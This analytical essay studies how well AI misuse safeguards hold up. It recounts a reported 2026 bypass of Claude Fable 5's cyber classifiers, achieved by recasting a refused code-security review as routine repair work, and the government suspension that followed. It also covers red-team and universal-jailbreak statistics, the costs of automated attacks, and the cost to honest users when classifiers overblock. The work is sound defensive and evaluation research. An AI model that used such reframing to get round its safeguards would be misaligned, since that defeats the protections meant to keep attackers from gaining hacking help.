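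*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, observes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI's help as a credible concern, though it doesn't estimate how likely one is. Even with correct instructions, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so the figure of one in a hundred could be much too high. If only one in 10,000 of the successful requests led to an attack, the same safeguard would allow one attack every thousand years. Whether stopping 99% of requests is good enough depends heavily on the share of successful requests that lead to an attack, which nobody has measured.

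## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported bypass

In June 2026 the US government had to decide how dangerous a jailbreak was when the industry had no agreed way to grade one. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 days after Anthropic launched it. The Commerce Department responded with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide for nearly three weeks.

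| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about the bypass |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| 26 June | The department lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws its restrictions |
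| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a retrained classifier |

### What testers had found by the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. In the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that the model without safeguards wrote a working attack on the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The trials left out some of the browser's usual defences. Only the safeguards therefore kept the public from using a much better hacking tool. When the safeguards detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to Opus 4.8.

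Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that work came from a public competition that drew about 100,000 attempts. Two succeeded, each on a single, fairly simple task. But the participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5, and they couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked. A private competition on Fable 5 produced 2,000 attempts and no successes. By the rule of thumb applied to Anthropic's earlier trials, if testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one per 333 hours.

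Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that did not refuse requests. The attacker had up to 400 turns to complete each short hacking task and could start again when the safeguards blocked it. It completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent five days adapting an earlier attack to the final safeguards and then got a safeguarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw. It spent about five more days on the automated technique that AISI had announced in February, but found no universal jailbreak.

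In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It planned to keep repairing them; for protection that nobody could repair, several days would be a low standard.

AISI tested the final version and made faster progress. Within a few hours, its experts had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. They were still working on this when Fable 5 launched. That day, Davies announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

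AISI asked readers not to compare these times with its results for other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The times therefore don't show that Fable 5 was weaker than the system that lasted seven hours in AISI's earlier tests. Skilled people could still get some forbidden answers on the first day, and Anthropic disclosed this before anyone in government raised concerns.

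### From Amazon's report to the order

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how Amazon's findings reached the government. Its researchers told Anthropic about the bypass promptly. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

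Those details come from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Publicly, an Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions.

The best public description of the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In a passage quoted by Willison, she says the researchers used published code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several more steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Fortune (2026) reported that she considered the bypass easy but concluded that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers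 using it.

On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had 90 minutes and had received no earlier warning. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Under it, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

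Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, not the jailbreak itself. Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, saw a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick called this risk unacceptable. Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) released a letter of 18 June in which members of Congress asked the department for the factual basis of its order and an explanation of its technical evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

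### Two accounts of the same bypass

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, set out the administration's case on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post. Anthropic had published its own account the night before.

| | Sacks's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
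| What the bypass did | Got through the guardrails around the hacking abilities of Mythos | Found a few minor, already known flaws |
| How serious it was | Serious, because it let people operate a cyberweapon | Narrow, and other public models could do the same |
| What the company should have done | Fixed the bypass or withdrawn the model, which its chief executive refused to do | Kept the model available, since a narrow jailbreak doesn't justify a recall |

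Sacks said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand. His claim that Anthropic refused to fix the bypass fits poorly with the deadline, if the deadline really was 90 minutes. Nobody is likely to retrain and test a classifier in that time, so withdrawing the model would have been the only practical way to comply. Anthropic did object to withdrawing the model, and it later fixed the bypass.

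Anthropic's main claim rests on its own tests, though other people could repeat them. Anthropic reported on 30 June that three less capable models (Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7) could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said all eight other models it tried could do that too, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

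These tests show that other models could match Amazon's results, but not how much further the same technique could have gone. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, so their exercise was a poor test of whether Fable 5 would also reveal flaws that weaker models miss. An official who knew how well the unguarded model wrote attacks had reason to ask that question, and trying the technique on much harder code would have been a direct way to answer it. After two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. That is probably right, but Anthropic also had the most to lose from a different finding.

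The bypass may also have been only part of the reason for the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor cited an unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 launched, amid distrust over how many organisations Anthropic had let use Mythos. The company was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, although Sacks denied that this had played any part. If any of these other concerns influenced the decision, the severity of the order is weak evidence of the severity of the jailbreak.

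A claim on Anthropic's side has a similar problem. According to teiss, a person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. If that is true, the order three days later is harder to explain, but an anonymous source close to one party is weak evidence.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence depends on which requests its classifiers block. A classifier can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the company sets it to block some that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Somebody who gets past the classifier may therefore reach only material inside the margin.

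For example, suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100, and only requests that score 70 or more are dangerous. Suppose also that someone finds a disguise that lowers any score by 20 points.

| Request | Normal score | Disguised score | If the classifier blocks from 70 | If it blocks from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a known flaw | 50 | 30 | Allowed even without the disguise | Disguise gets it through |
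| Write ransomware | 85 | 65 | Disguise gets it through | Still blocked |

With the line at 70, the disguise gets the dangerous request through. Lowering the line to 40 means the disguise gets only the harmless request through, but it also blocks every honest user whose request scores between 40 and 70. Even then, a disguise that lowers scores by 50 points would get the ransomware request through, and real disguises don't lower every score by the same amount.

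A wide margin also makes alarming reports more likely, because it blocks more harmless requests that people can then find ways to unblock. Each success looks like a serious jailbreak from the outside, since in both cases the model refuses a request and then complies with a reworded one. To tell them apart, an observer has to judge what the model supplied, which is why capability gain comes first among the severity criteria that Anthropic proposed after the suspension.

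After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should block. It divides requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses include ransomware and the sabotage of power or water supplies.
- High-risk dual use covers work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as writing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.
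- Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers still block a large share of these requests, and most of the safety margin lies here.
- Benign use includes fixing simple or already identified flaws.

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the last two categories. The code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw is harder to place. Anthropic called the whole exercise routine defensive work, yet it lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Its best answer is that much weaker models could write the same code, so an attacker gained nothing. That is a good reason to call the incident minor, but the classifier still let through one result of a kind that Anthropic wanted to stop, so officials had some reason to treat it as a failure.

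### The repair and its price

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but the first talks ended without agreement. Press accounts relayed by Herrera and Nolan said officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security specialists consider currently impossible. On 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick accepted that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5 to return to the organisations he listed. He withdrew the remaining controls four days later. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

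To fix the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier blocks the described technique in over 99% of cases, and that the responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It did not give a figure for variations on the technique.

The improvement in security was probably small, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. The new classifier also inconveniences programmers by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Security specialists had already found the launch version too strict. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM researcher who complained that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

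The suspension also harmed legitimate users. A British member of parliament complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, SiliconANGLE reported. Defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost it for at least two weeks, while weaker models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed on sale.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view fairly, the department's own specialists thought highly of even the old safeguards, which were in place when Lutnick issued his order.

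### Later changes and disputed jailbreaks

Anthropic says its staff narrowed Fable 5's biology block in August by rewriting the classifier's training rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting outside experts, and then retraining the classifier. The company had launched with the cruder version because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Anthropic later relaxed the cyber safeguards too, allowing users of Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code while still aiming to block the riskier dual-use work that Fable 5 blocked. Fable 5 had refused an almost identical request from Amazon's researchers, who then had to reword it. Anthropic had evidently decided that this part of the margin hindered honest users more than it protected anyone.

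Whether anyone has broken Fable 5 depends on what counts as a break. Pliny, who later withheld a different technique, claimed a jailbreak soon after launch. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the posted examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Schneier took the opposite view in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). A table of calendar times like the one for game consoles could therefore list Fable 5 as broken in a few days, based on Amazon's bypass alone, or as a censored observation, meaning it had not been broken when last checked.

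The stricter test is whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5, and FAR.AI didn't find one in its July tests either. The bypasses that Anthropic or AISI confirmed in June were all partial. AISI's came closest to being universal, and its experts had not finished when they reported their results.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI did not receive the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release, although the institute and Anthropic were still working together.

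## How much the low-stakes record can predict

Somebody claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its launch, and people make similar claims about nearly every new chatbot. Most of these claims concern low-stakes content. For them to help predict whether a model's safeguards on weapons and hacking will hold, they would have to be much more common for models where those safeguards are weak.

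### A signal that almost always appears

Suppose that 100 of 200 new models have weak high-stakes safeguards and 100 have strong ones. On the day of release, people publish a low-stakes bypass for all 100 models with weak high-stakes safeguards and for 98 of those with strong ones. Knowing only that a model has such a bypass raises the chance that its high-stakes safeguards are weak from 50% to 100 ÷ 198, or about 50.5%.

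Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate, gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of weak models with the signal ÷ share of strong models with it)

The ratio in brackets is 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, so the odds barely change. Ten independent signals of this strength would raise the estimate to only about 55%, and real bypasses are rarely independent because people copy them from one another.

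A first day without any bypass would be much more informative, since in this example only strong models last that long. But only two models in 200 do, and in practice the lack of a bypass might mean that hardly anyone had tried to find one.

Other observations could separate weak safeguards from strong ones much better. The percentages below are invented, and each row starts again from an estimate of 50%.

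| Observation | Weak models | Strong models | Chance of weakness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public low-stakes bypass on day one | 100% | 98% | 50.5% |
| The same technique also unlocks weapons answers | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| A technique published months ago still unlocks weapons answers | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| Paid experts find no universal jailbreak in 100 hours | 5% | 50% | 9% |

A developer can check whether each new public bypass also works on weapons requests. Often it won't, since AISI's experts needed 30 times as long to bypass one model's safeguards on biological misuse as on other harmful requests.

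Even a jailbreak for one kind of weapon may not work for another. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's July tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe trying 1,500 combinations of known techniques in five high-stakes domains. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests. For Grok 4.5, they found universal jailbreaks in four domains (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking) but none in biology.

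The biology result may partly reflect the scoring. When people checked a sample of answers, they found that the automated grader had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, a technique that worked on all 72 requests would get credit for about 48, but it needed 54 to count as universal. Reaching that threshold was still possible, since ten techniques did so on the older Grok 4.3.

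Direct tests in the relevant domain can show large differences between models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 prompts about malicious hacking. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time.

### What the record leaves out

Successful breaks are more newsworthy than failed attempts, so press coverage can overstate how often controls fail. Suppose people break 50 of 100 controls within a month, and reporters cover 80% of those breaks but only 10% of the controls that hold. The public would read about 40 breaks and five controls that held, and might conclude that 89% of controls fail within a month. A complete list, such as one of every game that used Denuvo, avoids this problem as long as it includes the censored observations,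 such as games that have not yet been cracked.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Nobody knows how many people took the drug, felt fine and reported nothing. Likewise, nobody counts the people who tried to jailbreak a chatbot and gave up.

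Secret breaks bias the record in the other direction and make controls look stronger. An intelligence agency that finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and others may not publish the same method until months later. *Missing data as data* compares two cities where nobody who answered a survey reported a burglary. If 99% of residents answered, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% did, the same result is much weaker evidence. The share of private jailbreaks that get reported is presumably closer to 10% than to 99%.

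The choice of starting date can reverse a comparison, as well as change a measured lifetime. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from Windows. Microsoft claimed that a new way of developing software had reduced security flaws by 45%, because people found 66 in Windows Vista's first year and 119 in Windows XP during the same period. But XP was six years old by then, and people had found only 28 in its own first year.

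How long a control lasts also depends on both its strength and how much interest it attracts from attackers. Suppose that each attacker has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a control in any week. With 1,000 attackers, the control would last about a week on average. An equally strong control with ten attackers would last nearly two years. Someone who saw only the dates would think the control with ten attackers was a hundred times stronger.

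### The honeymoon after release

Clark and colleagues studied how attackers' interest and experience affect the discovery of software flaws. Users tend to report ordinary bugs fastest just after a program comes out, when the obvious ones are still there. If security flaws followed the same pattern, software would be most vulnerable in its first weeks.

Clark and colleagues collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular products, including operating systems and web browsers. They matched these with a database of more than 30,000 exploitable flaws that became public between January 1999 and January 2008. For each version, they compared the time from release to the first flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. If the first period was longer, they counted the version as having had a honeymoon.

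A honeymoon occurred in 431 of the 700 versions, or 62%. The median time to the first flaw was 110 days, with times ranging from one day to more than three years. At the median, the first flaw took 1.54 times as long to appear as the second, and for major releases it took 1.8 times as long.

Of the first flaws, 77% also affected earlier versions, where nobody had reported them. The honeymoon ratio was about half as high when the first flaw was in older code as when the flaw was new. The researchers concluded that in this early period, attackers' familiarity with a program matters more than the quality of its code. They suggested that finding one flaw may teach people how to find similar ones, give them reusable tools or attract other attackers, but they did not test these explanations.

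The size of the effect is uncertain. A version needs at least two known flaws to have a ratio, so the method leaves out versions with fewer. The medians for open-source software (1.23) and closed-source software (1.48) are both below the overall figure of 1.54, which is hard to reconcile. More importantly, about a fifth of first flaws were already public when the new version came out. Once the researchers allowed for these, the median time fell to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, so the typical version had no honeymoon.

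Chatbot filters rarely last long after release before someone breaks them, perhaps because jailbreakers can reuse skills from the previous model. Far fewer people have practised breaking biological safeguards, so a first month without a jailbreak there may reflect attackers' inexperience. If the pattern holds, the first universal jailbreak for a model is a reason to expect a second one sooner. A developer can also launch a model with a flaw that is already public, as happened with the system that AISI broke in ten minutes.

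### What the absence of attacks can show

Cormac Herley, who co-wrote the paper on why careless internet users mostly escape harm, points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no number of uneventful years shows a system to be secure, because a successful attack may still come, and one is enough to show that the system is insecure. He had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't make it a good password.

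The same reasoning applies to predictions that safeguards will fail. Herley's fifteen years don't refute the claim that somebody will guess his password, because the claim has no deadline. Steil's prediction that people eventually break every popular locked device had no deadline either. It came true for the Xbox One after twelve years, but another fifty years without a break wouldn't have disproved it. The prediction that people will break the safeguards on AI becomes testable only with a date, a definition of a break and some account of who is trying.

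Softer claims, such as that a measure "improves security", can be just as hard to test. Herley gives three reasons why a useful measure may make no visible difference:

- It may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
- Attackers may be using an easier route for now.
- The attack may be rare. If it affects one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of people for several years to detect any benefit.

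Mass-casualty attacks with AI's help would be far rarer than that, so counting attacks can't show whether a weapons safeguard works or whether it is needed.

Herley worries mainly that security measures pile up. New threats can always justify another rule, but no observation can show that an existing rule was unnecessary, so users end up with dozens of instructions about passwords and no way to rank them. A developer that blocks whole subjects could fall into the same habit. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a measurable difference. Anthropic's early classifier test met that standard, because it compared the same jailbreak attempts with and without the classifiers. Equal success rates would have shown that the classifiers did nothing against those attempts.

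*Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a more hopeful view of claims that can't be proved. It argues that security claims should develop as scientific theories do, with people refining them in response to each counterexample. On this view, a published jailbreak helps most when it shows which part of a developer's claim was wrong.

### When testers break everything

If testers break every one of *n* systems, we can calculate a lower limit on *q*, the share of all such systems they could break. The chance of *n* successes in a row is *q*^*n*. The lowest *q* that keeps this chance at 5% or more is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 1 − 3/*n* when *n* is large. This is the lower limit with 95% confidence, and it follows from the same rule of three used earlier for tests with no breaks.

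| Systems tested, all broken | Exact lower limit | 1 − 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | 74% | 70% |
| 30 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 97% | 97% |

AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems by late 2025 and found a universal jailbreak in every one whose safeguards it attacked. It used several kinds of test and didn't say how many systems it had attacked. If it attacked 30, its experts could probably break at least 90% of systems like these.

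That conclusion assumes that the 30 were a random sample of systems, but AISI chose leading models and often worked with their developers, and a sample from 2025 can't include the safeguards of 2027. The formula also assumes that the results were independent. If the 30 models shared five basic designs, there would be closer to five independent tests, and the lower limit would fall to 55%. The testers' skill and the time allowed would also have to stay the same.

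The limit concerns only whether a system breaks, so a break that took ten minutes counts the same as one that took seven hours. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. The equivalent questions for a safeguard are how skilled the attackers were and how many hours they spent.

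All eleven devices on Steil's list with definite lifetimes were also cracked, which gives a lower limit of about 76% on the share cracked among popular locked gadgets of that period. But the list contains no AI safeguards, so the formula doesn't justify extending the result to them. Applying it to a weapons classifier assumes that the two kinds of control are alike, and the 76% figure is not evidence for that assumption.

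### Evidence from the same domain

Tests in the same domain don't require extrapolating from another one, and even tests that take little effort can be informative. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 of their combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer design the other 500.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 designed by an expert |
|---|---|---|
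| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert did far better than the automated search, but mostly against the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of two models (Grok and Gemini) and five domains, the two methods' success rates followed almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A developer could therefore use a cheap automated search to decide where to send its experts. Some agreement was to be expected, though, because both methods drew on the same 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful.

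The zero results are also limited evidence. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random tries is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3%. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 of them could still work.

How long a developer takes to repair a safeguard may matter as much as how hard it is to break. If attackers find a new public jailbreak an average of 90 days after the last repair, and each repair takes 30 days, the safeguard is broken for 30 days in every 120, or 25% of the time. Doubling the time it takes to find a jailbreak would reduce this to 14%. Cutting the repair time to a week instead would reduce it to 7%.

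Developers also need to put a number on detection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's framework mentioned "a high overall recall rate" (recall is the share of harmful requests that the defences catch) but set no minimum. Outsiders can't check a promise like that. They would also need to know how many attackers the company notices before those attackers get enough answers to be dangerous.

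### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, including Davies, 2025) shows how a developer could use red-teamers' hours to estimate harm.

Testers first try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain for each hour spent evading the safeguards. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the experiment, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account, as measured by a separate team.

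The developer then estimates the risk from novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000:

annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of serious attempts a year, and *D* is the average damage if one succeeds. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on the project, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given chance of success, without changing what the model knows. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model and subtracts the risk without any model.

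A safeguard that everyone can eventually beat may still be useful, and a much simplified, invented example shows why. In it, ten people a year attempt an attack, and 5% of those who complete the work succeed.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 150 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Model with safeguards | 80 | 10% | 0.05 |

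Safeguards cut the number of attacks the model adds by 87%, from 0.23 a year to 0.03, even though anyone who keeps trying for 80 days gets all the help they want. If somebody published a jailbreak that removed the extra 60 days, the risk would start rising back towards 0.25.

If safeguards collapsed, the risk would not cross the developer's limit at once, because attackers would still need time to finish an attack. In a simulation with illustrative figures, Clymer and colleagues found that it took three months. A developer that always repaired its safeguards or restricted access within one month would therefore stay below the limit. To notice the collapse in time, it would have to keep testing after launch and might buy jailbreaks on black markets.

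This model doesn't fit a government, which has far more money and skill than a novice. It also doesn't fit an attack that needs only a few answers or a few days, since the attack could be over before any repair, and the paper leaves such threats for later work. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try. The paper calls the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and a developer that wanted a reassuring answer could probably choose parameters that produce one.

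Research is starting to supply some of the missing figures. AISI found that non-experts using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. If one in ten could write such a plan with the internet alone, about one in three could with a model. Writing a plan is only one step, so this result measures only part of *p*(*t*).

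*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using expected harm to set comparable limits across companies, with separate estimates for hacking and biology. The estimates would depend on both what a model can do and how a company releases it, so an open-weight model and an equally capable hosted one could fall on different sides of a limit.

### When both sides use AI

All the figures for how long past copy protection and content filters lasted come from a period when people did the attacking, and that is changing quickly. AISI estimated in late 2025 that the length of hacking task an AI model could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. It had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. By June 2026, Fable 5 without safeguards could usually write a working attack on Firefox.

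Automation has made some jailbreaks very cheap. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert charging $200 an hour would earn $58 in 17 minutes. The estimates leave out the cost of building the search software, so they apply to an attacker who already has similar software. AISI's automated technique targeted much better defences.

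Developers can use the same software. Timm and colleagues say that their method could produce millions of test prompts for improving safeguards, and that weaknesses that are easy to find this way are also easy to fix. The results for Grok suggest that not every developer takes full advantage of this. Between versions 4.3 and 4.5, the ten universal jailbreaks for biology disappeared, but the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or grew.

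In January 2025, Williams-King and colleagues forecast that attackers would keep winning, partly because a study of nine attacks and four defences had found the defences "generally ineffective". So far they have been right that determined experts can get through, as AISI did in spring 2026 when it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But they also said that new attacks took far fewer resources to develop than new defences. By July 2026 that was still true of Grok and Gemini, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood all 1,500 combinations. Timm and colleagues attribute that resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences, including classifiers.

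Faster tools should affect fixed and repairable controls differently. Nobody can strengthen the protection on a console's chip or a downloaded model after release, so better attack software can only shorten the time it lasts. Denuvo's long spell with few cracks depended on a shortage of people able to crack it, and AI that could do their work would end that shortage. The developer of a hosted model can repair its safeguards, so the outcome there depends on whether attackers or the developer gain more from automation.
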